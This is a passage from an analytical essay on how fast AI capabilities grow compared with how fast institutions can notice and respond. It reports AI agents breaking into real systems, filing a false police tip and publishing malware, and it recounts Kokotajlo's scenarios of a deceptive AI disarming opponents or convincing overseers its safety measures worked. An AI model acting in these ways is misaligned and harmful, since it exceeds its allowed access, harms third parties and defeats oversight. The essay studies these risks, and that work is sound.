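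Yudkowsky and Soares argued that speed hardly matters, using an analogy in which people try to enslave dragons. Whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, they will burn their masters once they are mature. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody can know whether the speed of their growth would affect how safe people could make them. This is a fair objection to the analogy, but their own case still lacks an estimate of how long AI will spend in the middle of the continuum.

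### Harm that doesn't wait for adoption

*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from observing that effects arrive gradually to concluding that AI resembles past technologies, because the effects may be gradual only at first. The 2026 figures can't show whether the effects will speed up, because a slow spread and an accelerating one look much the same early on.

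AI developers can also use AI in their own research, which hardly depends on adoption by the rest of the economy. They can start using a new model as soon as training ends. They don't need customers for this, and the people who have to learn the new tool are often the ones who built it. Narayanan told an audience of AI researchers that their community was the first to face the question of how to adapt, and that capabilities in software engineering and AI research were advancing very rapidly. Staff at Anthropic already estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as fast, while three-quarters of American businesses don't use it at all.

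Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that internal use is still deployment, and that people can regulate it like any other. That is true, but then the relevant speed limit is the one inside a few AI companies, and data about the average workplace are weak evidence about it. A developer can use its own systems without waiting for hospitals and law firms to adopt them, though it still has to wait for chips and training runs.

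Kokotajlo made a broader version of this argument several years before *AI 2027*, to criticize people who use world output to date AI's arrival or judge the speed of takeoff. In his view, the date that matters is the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk. He argues that some set of AI capabilities will speed up economic growth after some delay, and that another set will bring about the point of no return after a delay of its own. Anyone who uses output as a warning therefore has to show that the two sets are closely related and the delays similar.

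He listed several ways in which the point of no return could come first:

- To accelerate the world economy, people have to design products, test them, build factories and compete with established firms. Seizing political or military power may take less time.
- Replacing ordinary workers requires AI that is cheaper than they are. A single system that costs a million dollars a day could still be worth running as the power behind a political faction.
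- Rival governments might hoard their best AI, so that it never appears in the market.
- AI that is good at persuasion might damage public debate so badly that people can no longer agree on what to do about the risk.
- An AI with the wrong goals might only need to convince those in charge that its safety measures had worked, which many respected people would probably be saying anyway.

Kokotajlo claimed that the connection between output and danger is too loose for output to serve as a guide. He didn't claim that output must lag behind danger, since the point of no return might come years after growth picks up, or at the same time.

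He supported it with the history of European empires. By his account, Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies by 1700 and dominated the world's oceans, but world output stayed roughly on its ancient trend until growth picked up noticeably around 1850. A native ruler who waited for faster growth in world output before responding would have acted far too late.

One critic replied that the signs were visible earlier in the right countries. Britain's population grew by about 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, roughly twice as fast as the world's. Kokotajlo agreed that the leading countries' output is a better measure than world output, and that the history supports him less than he had thought. But the correction also helps his case against relying on averages. If growth first shows up in the leading region, someone looking for an early sign in 2026 should study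 the companies that use AI most, not the average American business.

He also described how Christiano's output-based test could give the wrong answer. In one scenario, new technologies take years to spread, but a deceptive AI needs little time to disarm its opponents. Output growth later jumps from 3% to 300%, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though there were plenty of warnings and many competing AI systems beforehand. In another, a government gathers most of the country's computing power and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI is too expensive to transform the economy but clever enough to outmanoeuvre its opponents, and output then rises gradually enough for the takeoff to count as slow.

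Kokotajlo would judge the speed of takeoff by the conditions people face as they approach the point of no return. He would ask whether they have had smaller failures to learn from, whether many people are worried, how varied the AI systems are, how many groups control them, and how strange and fast-changing the world has become. These conditions are harder to measure than output, but much closer to what people need to correct a mistake.

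### Physical technology as a yardstick

Progress in physical technology, like world output, can be used to judge takeoff by its effects. Cotra's 2026 measure is how many years of ordinary scientific and engineering progress in areas such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft fit into one calendar year. A year of ordinary progress is the average yearly progress that people made in these fields over the past 20 years.

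On the fast view Cotra describes, AI research speeds itself up and produces vastly superhuman AI within months, and physical technology hardly changes until that AI exists. On the slow view, the feedback loop isn't complete until AI has also automated the physical work of making chips and everything else AI needs, so physical technology speeds up earlier and more gradually. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the risk expect neither, and think automating science would speed it up modestly or only keep it at its present pace.

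The yardstick helps measure how much a lead or a delay matters. If physical technology advances by two years in each calendar year, a country that is six months ahead has a one-year technological lead. If it advances by 100 years, the same six months give a 50-year lead, which could be decisive in a war. Slowing down is also more useful at the faster rate. Cotra would welcome a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before having to deal with that of 2200.

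This measure captures changes that output misses, such as a new weapon that can shift the balance of power without adding much to anyone's income. It also accounts for the bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Kapoor and colleagues discuss the claim that AI may accelerate drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Such trials would limit how many years of progress fit into one calendar year, and reforming them would raise that number.

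Physical technology, though, would give warning too late, much as output would. In the fast scenario, it barely advances until the AI is already far beyond human control. Cotra notes that the AI's own abilities would rise rapidly but smoothly throughout that period, so people who wanted a warning would have to track those abilities directly.

### From compute to capability, and from capability to harm

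The two delays can be added to the correction window. Keep *G* as the gap in capability, but let *r* now stand for the yearly growth of compute in orders of magnitude, and β for the rate at which compute turns into capability. If *D* is the time that passes between the arrival of a dangerous capability and irreversible harm, people have

W = G / (β · r) + D.

With a gap of two orders of magnitude, tenfold yearly growth in compute and a β of 0.5, the window is four years plus *D*. People have 14 years if *D* is ten years, but just over four if *D* is a month.

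Those who expect slow effects therefore have to show that *D* is long for the worst harms, and the adoption data don't measure that. They mostly show how quickly useful products spread through ordinary workplaces. A long *D* also helps only if people notice the capability during that time and can still withdraw or contain the system that has it. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their evaluation project into an early-warning system for AI agents that cross thresholds for real-world impact, which would address the first condition.

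Growth in compute is not enough to show that the window is short. Those who fear a short window also need a measure of capability that tracks danger and evidence that it rises quickly as compute grows. They also need a plausible route from a model inside a company to irreversible harm that avoids slow steps, such as the laboratory work that Collier's biologists thought a bioweapon would require, or the factories that Kokotajlo thought economic growth would require. Kokotajlo's scenarios of political takeover show that such a route is conceivable, but not how likely it is or how capable an AI would have to be to follow it.

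Slow-moving institutions can also make the danger worse if attackers or AI developers move faster than they do. Hospitals, banks and government departments that take years to adopt a useful AI tool may take just as long to adopt a defence against a harmful one. Gallup found that only 26% of US employees say their employer has communicated a clear plan for using AI.

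## How fast the measured trends have been

People have measured the growth rate more often than any other quantity that determines the correction window, but the result depends on what they measure. Since 2018, writers have claimed tenfold annual growth for raw computing power, effective compute and the length of the tasks that AI can complete. That figure stopped being true of raw computing power years ago. It is roughly true of effective compute, and may have been true of task length since about 2024.

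### Compute and effective compute

*AI and Compute*, which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published at OpenAI in 2018, estimated how much computing went into the largest training runs from 2012 onwards. It found that the amount had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown about 11.5-fold a year, and had risen 300,000-fold in a little over five years.

Training compute did not keep growing at that pace. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training took 3.1 × 10²³ calculations for GPT-3 (2020), 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 (2023) and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). The rise from GPT-3 to Grok 4 is about 1,600-fold in just over five years, or 4.2-fold a year. At the 2018 trend, it would have been roughly 270,000-fold. These estimates are rough, and the range for GPT-4 alone runs from 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵, but errors of that size are too small to explain the difference.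 Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for the leading models as a group was similar, at four- to fivefold a year.

Budgets were bound to limit the old pace. By Davidson's figures, a dollar buys only about a quarter more computing each year, so a developer whose training runs grew 11.5-fold a year would have had to spend around nine times as much each year as the year before.

Algorithms have improved too. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is equivalent to having 2.8 times as much compute each year. Combined with 4.5-fold annual growth in compute itself, this means effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, with a range of 8-fold to 24-fold from the uncertainty about algorithms alone. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from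 early 2026, uses similar figures of three- to fourfold a year for compute and about tenfold for effective compute.

Compute tracks ability only loosely across individual models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about an eighth as much compute as Grok 4, which came out a month earlier, yet GPT-5 did at least as well on METR's tasks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Compute is an input, and a tenfold increase in it may produce a large or a small gain in ability. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure ability itself. It is the length of tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human.

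The method appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a program can check. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The curve has roughly this form:

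p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. If *b* is 1, an AI with a two-hour horizon completes half-hour tasks 80% of the time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An AI with that horizon can't necessarily do everything a professional does in two hours. Like new hires, the people METR times know nothing about the project beforehand, so they take longer than an experienced colleague would. Real work is also messier than the test tasks, and agents do worse on messy tasks. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always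 failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

These problems affect the length of the time horizon more than its growth rate. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons. The number of hours is therefore a doubtful guide to whether AI can replace a programmer, but the rate at which it rises is somewhat more reliable.

### From a seven-month doubling to tenfold a year

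In METR's original data, GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in 2019, GPT-4 about five minutes in March 2023 and GPT-5 over two hours in August 2025. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

In January 2026 METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take people at least eight hours, up from 14. The long-run trend hardly changed, but the recent trend became steeper.

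| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (range 107 to 161) | 7-fold (range 5 to 11) |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

*METR Time Horizons* uses a round figure of 3.5 months for the doubling time of recent models, which means about tenfold growth a year. This rate is between the two recent trends in the table.

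Some of the steepening came from the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks, and the revision shortened it by about a fifth. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new set is better, but it probably has a slightly different spread of difficulty, and that modest change was enough to alter the slope.

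Readers of *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 looked like a leap at 50% reliability, but at 80% it lay on a straight line through earlier models. Results at the two thresholds had previously moved together, so part of the leap may have been noise. One reader reported that some of METR's staff suspected the same.

The post predicted that the fast rate would be temporary. It attributed much of the gain to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. Developers had used little compute on this at first, so they could multiply it quickly. Once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of total compute, the amount used on it could grow only about as fast as the total. The post's best guess was a slowdown in 2026 and 2027, back to a doubling every seven months. Even so, two years at the faster rate would have made horizons about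 ten times as long as on the old trend, equivalent to two extra years of progress at the old rate.

### Too few long tasks

METR's measurements became less certain as AI improved. In January, it estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 fails half the time on tasks that take people 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. Of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest. It was also running out of tasks that the AI fails, and without plenty of those, the top of the curve is hard to fit.

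Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 12 times the bottom, so the uncertainty about this one model was larger than a year's progress at the tenfold annual rate.

Lee (2026) warned in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November capability update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), was titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

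Such measurements are hard to use as a warning because the tests lose precision just as time horizons become long enough to matter most. New tests take time to develop. Timing one professional on an eight-hour task takes a working day, and METR needs several timings of each task for a good average.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR published forecasts for the year. The longest horizon then was Claude Opus 4.5's, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of December. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

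The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 came the next month. Going from 5 hours to 24 takes 2.3 doublings, and going from 5 to 12 takes 1.3, so more than half of the rise expected for the year had apparently happened by February. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra called her forecasts much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

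She was right not to take the 12-hour estimate literally. The bottom of the range, 5.3 hours, would have meant almost no progress since Claude Opus 4.5. The results on individual tasks were better evidence. METR had 19 software tasks that it expected to take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, work that would take a person weeks or months.

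Cotra had expected exponential growth and allowed for some acceleration, but she underestimated the rate. If 1.3 doublings took two and a half months instead of the nine months the old trend implied, AI was about half a year ahead of schedule. That is tiny on AI Impacts' scale, but it was enough to make a careful annual forecast look out of date in its second month.

The forecast may never get a clean test, because 24 hours is longer than METR's tasks can reliably measure. Cotra also doubted that the time horizon would keep its meaning for much longer tasks. Debugging a failing test is hard to divide among people, but several people can share a month-long project. If an AI can do each part and coordinate the whole, its measured horizon could jump from weeks to years without a comparable gain in ability. Some future steepening of the curve may therefore result from how the horizon is measured.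 One of Cotra's colleagues suggested measuring how long a large team would need instead.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's tasks are mostly about software, so a broader measure is a useful comparison. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks (37, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*) into one scale for comparing models. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

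Epoch AI compared how well one straight line and two straight lines fit the best score available at each date from December 2021 to December 2025. Two lines fit better, with a bend on April 8, 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before the bend and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85 (90% range 1.3 to 3.1). The bend could have come at any time between March 2023 and August 2024. When Epoch AI resampled its 17 record-setting scores, two lines fit better than one in 80 to 90% of cases, depending on the criterion. It didn't test a smooth curve that steepens gradually, so the date of the bend may mean little.

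A fixed gain in points on this index corresponds roughly to multiplying the time horizon by a fixed factor. GPT-5 is 24 points above GPT-4, and its horizon is about 26 times as long in METR's original data and about 60 times as long in the revised data. Judging by these two models, a tenfold longer horizon corresponds to 13 to 17 points. A gain of 15 points a year is therefore close to a tenfold increase in horizon a year, the rate that the recent time horizons suggested. The two measures test some of the same skills, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

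Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and tested how well each curve predicted held-out data. Three of the measures had accelerated: the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks. Across those three, a separate line for reasoning models predicted best. These models started above the old trend and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the precise rate is uncertain.

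The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning problems, with no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models to work within these limits. It also notes that the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect an acceleration reliably. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

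With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI put the rate at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the earlier kind. The last model to set a record in that data was Claude Fable 5, released in June, which scored 162.5, compared with 162.0 on the straight trend line for that date. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July, scored about a point lower. Progress among publicly available models had therefore been fast but steady for almost two years.

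### A change of slope and a jump

Epoch AI's two trend lines separate the initial jump from the change in slope. On September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the line for reasoning models stood 4.7 points above the older line, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026, it was 18 points above where the older line would have been, or nearly three years of progress at the old rate. A little over two years of that lead came from the steeper slope, and the rest came from the jump.

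There was a discontinuity in 2024, but it was small by AI Impacts' standard, and a gradualist could fairly count the episode as support for continuity. It still left much less time to correct mistakes, because a twelve-point rise on the index takes almost two years at the old rate and ten months at the new one.

A change in slope is better treated as a different kind of surprise from a jump. A jump immediately makes forecasts based on the old trend wrong by a fixed amount, while the error from a change in slope starts at zero and grows, so it takes longer to notice and ends up larger. Epoch AI published its analysis about two years after the change in slope it found.

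A bend in the trend on one index could be a smooth curve on another, and a jump could disappear. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale for AI capability on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius does for temperature. He says the true trend may be a distorted version of the measured one.

That objection is serious for the debate about continuity, but it doesn't change the length of the correction window. Stretching or squeezing the scale while keeping better systems above worse ones changes the sizes of the steps and the shape of the curve, but not the dates. If one system gives the first clear warning and another is the first that could do irreversible harm, the same number of months separates them on every such scale, so people who disagree about whether progress was smooth can still agree about how long they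 had to correct mistakes.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public models give an incomplete picture, because developers have better ones they haven't released. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

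METR estimated from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration, but thought other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025.

The statistical range understates the uncertainty. With other reasonable choices in the analysis, the figure runs from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. The figure for Anthropic's models alone may be higher because its earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because the company tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. Overall, METR judged the figure to be about 2 and said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only tasks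 with clear specifications.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it wouldn't have settled the matter either.

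Unreleased models made a large difference to the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview and an unchanged rate otherwise, but that Anthropic's internal models rule this out. This would explain why Epoch AI's line for public models stayed straight until June while METR found acceleration inside one company. Public models therefore give a delayed warning, and the delay matters more as progress speeds up.

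Weaker evidence had pointed in the same direction earlier in the year. Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that even if coding is only part of the job, standard economic models imply that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new code was as good as the old. Others at METR disagreed. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR had found the company's staff survey too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Soon after Claude Mythos Preview appeared, Todd wrote that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

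The uncertainty matters because one of Anthropic's safety thresholds is progress at twice the fastest rate that developers had sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In August the company said publicly that AI wasn't yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its private report gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning line. Because this measurement has a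 range of 1.5 to 2.8, it can't show whether the company is above or below two.

The comparison period makes the result more striking. Epoch AI found that progress sped up at almost exactly March 2024, so METR was comparing the past year with a trend that was already nearly twice as steep as the one before it. If the two indices are comparable, Anthropic's progress went from about 8 points a year to 15 and then to 29. Closing a gap of 30 points would take 3.6 years at the first rate, 1.9 years at the second and one year at the third. With METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, it would take about 17 months. Either way, the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* expected for 2026 hadn't happened at Anthropic by October.

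### Cyberattacks on simulated networks

Progress in one dangerous ability over time is easier to picture than index points and doublings. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself. Its experts build simulated computer networks in which an attacker must complete a series of steps, each opening the way to the next. The networks used in spring 2026 had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there didn't show that an AI could break into a well-protected company.

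One of these networks, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's systems and takes 32 steps to complete. No model had finished it until April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish, also in three of ten attempts. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview then finished in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a network that simulates an industrial control system, and did so in three of ten attempts.

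A small improvement in reliability at each step can produce such a jump in completed attacks. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a single failure ended the attack, a 30% chance of finishing would require 96.3% reliability on each step, and a 60% chance would require 98.4%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that the ability to carry out cyberattacks increasingly comes as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy.

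AI cyber capabilities have grown faster than AISI forecast. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could reliably complete was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A tenfold rise takes about 27 months at the first rate and 16 months at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then surpassed projections again.

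## How long people and institutions take to notice and respond

The UK AI Security Institute studies AI full time, yet cyber capabilities advanced faster than it forecast. Most of the people who would have to act on its findings learn of them later and respond more slowly.

It takes time for people and institutions to notice a problem and decide how to respond, and for the response to take effect. These stages can overlap, and legislators may even start work on a law before the problem it ends up addressing exists.

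Capability rises more during the same lag when growth is faster, so it helps to count lags in doublings. If a response takes *L* months and capability doubles every *T* months, it doubles *L/T* times before the response and ends up 2^(*L/T*) times as high. METR's time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every 4.3 months since 2023. A 14-month lag spans two doublings at the first rate, a fourfold rise, and 3.3 at the second, a nearly tenfold rise. Whether the response comes too late depends on how the lag compares with the correction window.

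### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It could first enforce the Act against the makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in August 2026, 64 months later. That is enough time for about 9 doublings if each takes seven months, or about 15 if each takes 4.3 months.

The 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act regulated AI by its use, with strict rules for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, but had no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the Act was still being negotiated. The European Parliament added duties for the makers of general-purpose models in June 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement that December.

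The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, applied from February 2025. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

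| Stage | Months | Doublings at 7 months | Doublings at 4.3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal to political agreement | 32 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| Agreement to entry into force | 8 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Entry into force to duties for general-purpose models | 12 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Duties to enforcement powers | 12 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Total | 64 | 9.1 | 14.9 |

The true number of doublings is between the two totals, because growth sped up along the way. It is about 13 if time horizons doubled every seven months until the start of 2023 and every 4.3 months afterwards. Time horizons went from minutes to many hours between the negotiators' agreement and the start of enforcement.

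Half of the 64 months went into deciding and half into making the decision take effect. The second half is the more surprising. Once ChatGPT had shown legislators what the proposal was missing, they needed only about a year to agree on rules for such models, but almost three more years passed before anyone could enforce them. Much of that delay was deliberate, since legislators wanted to give companies time to comply and the Commission time to prepare. They could have chosen a shorter period. (Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027.)

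Counting in doublings makes the EU look slower than it is. Companies had to start changing their behaviour before the Commission could punish them, so the Act had some effect earlier than the total suggests. The 64 months also went into building powers that the Commission now has, so a decision to restrict a dangerous model next year might take only weeks or months.

How much the delay weakens a rule also depends on the rule's content. A duty to report serious incidents stays useful as models get stronger, but a fixed numerical threshold goes out of date. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 had taken about twice that many when the negotiators agreed on the threshold, and by July 2025 Grok 4 had taken 50 times as many. The threshold still covers the most powerful models, but it now covers less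 powerful ones too. The Commission can change it without a new law, which is a sensible precaution for a rule that takes years to come into force.

### Incidents that developers found late

In several incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026, the slowest part was noticing that anything had happened.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the developer told those affected |
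|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 |
| Claude submits a false tip to the Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 |
| Claude models break into three organisations' systems | From April | July 24 | From July 27 |
| A Claude model breaks into another real system | January | August or early September | By September 9 |

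The Australian case has the fullest record because the government published almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, between about 4 and 5 a.m. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs.

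Another 29 days passed before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Agency staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They began validating the flaw after the weekend and confirmed it on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of the flaw nine days after the email arrived.

News of the breach took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and another 29 to tell the government, which took nine more to inform the prime minister's office. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and its handling of the response, and said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) adds that the model was for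 internal use only and lacked the safeguards on OpenAI's public products.

The false police tip was a smaller matter, but it took nearly as long to come out. Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip saying it remembered seeing someone who matched a description. As ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports, Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out filling in forms. The company found the tip 72 days later and told the police nine days after that, a delay the police called unacceptable. Homicide investigators never received the tip because the police's own crude filter had already flagged it as spam, which did more good than the eventual discovery.

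The January intrusion shows how a mistake can be repeated before anyone notices it. It happened in a cybersecurity test in which Claude was supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. By the time Anthropic found the transcript, three other Claude models had broken into real systems in tests that the same partner had built with the same kind of fault, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). If someone had read the January transcript when it was new, they could have closed the connection before the other three incidents. The delay was roughly seven months, or one to one and a half doublings.

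The Medicare and police lags were shorter by this measure, each lasting about 0.6 to 0.7 of a doubling at the faster rate. Similar lags also occur with break-ins by humans. In 2017, hackers spent 76 days inside the credit agency Equifax's systems before its staff noticed, and the company waited about 40 more days to tell the public. If AI improves no faster than it has so far, the model people are studying after a lag of two or three months will be only somewhat weaker than the current one.

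But doublings measure how fast AI improves, not how fast an AI system acts. An AI system can cause harm within an hour, and defences against harm that fast need to be in place beforehand. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public site for sharing Python code. In the hour or so that the package was available, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. PyPI's automatic security tools removed it long before anyone at Anthropic knew it existed.

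Developers also can't count on victims to raise the alarm. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected the break-ins. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did detect one by an OpenAI agent in July. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. All of these agents left complete records on their developers' servers, and there is little sign that they were trying to hide. An AI that was trying to hide would presumably take longer to find.

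### Two fast responses

Some institutions have acted within days. On October 1, 2026, arXiv, the largest site on which researchers post papers before peer review, announced a limit of two submissions a month per person, effective the same day. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called it a stopgap while arXiv works out what the new normal should be. The site had received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly number doubled in about seven and a half years, then again in about two, largely because AI makes papers faster to write. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

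Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, slower than the recent trend of nearly 3% a month. One month of data is too little to tell whether the cap is working. The cap applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expected large collaborations to get round it by taking turns submitting.

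arXiv could move quickly because it controls its own website. Nobody had to persuade a parliament, and a bad rule would be easy to reverse. The decision still came only after submissions had doubled. A quick decision that follows a slow recognition of the problem can leave the total lag long.

Responding to new weaknesses in encryption required many more parties to act. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company, testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had told operators of national security systems to switch at once to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics. Eight technology companies, including the two AI developers, backed that call the same day. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws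 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the technical chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate threat.

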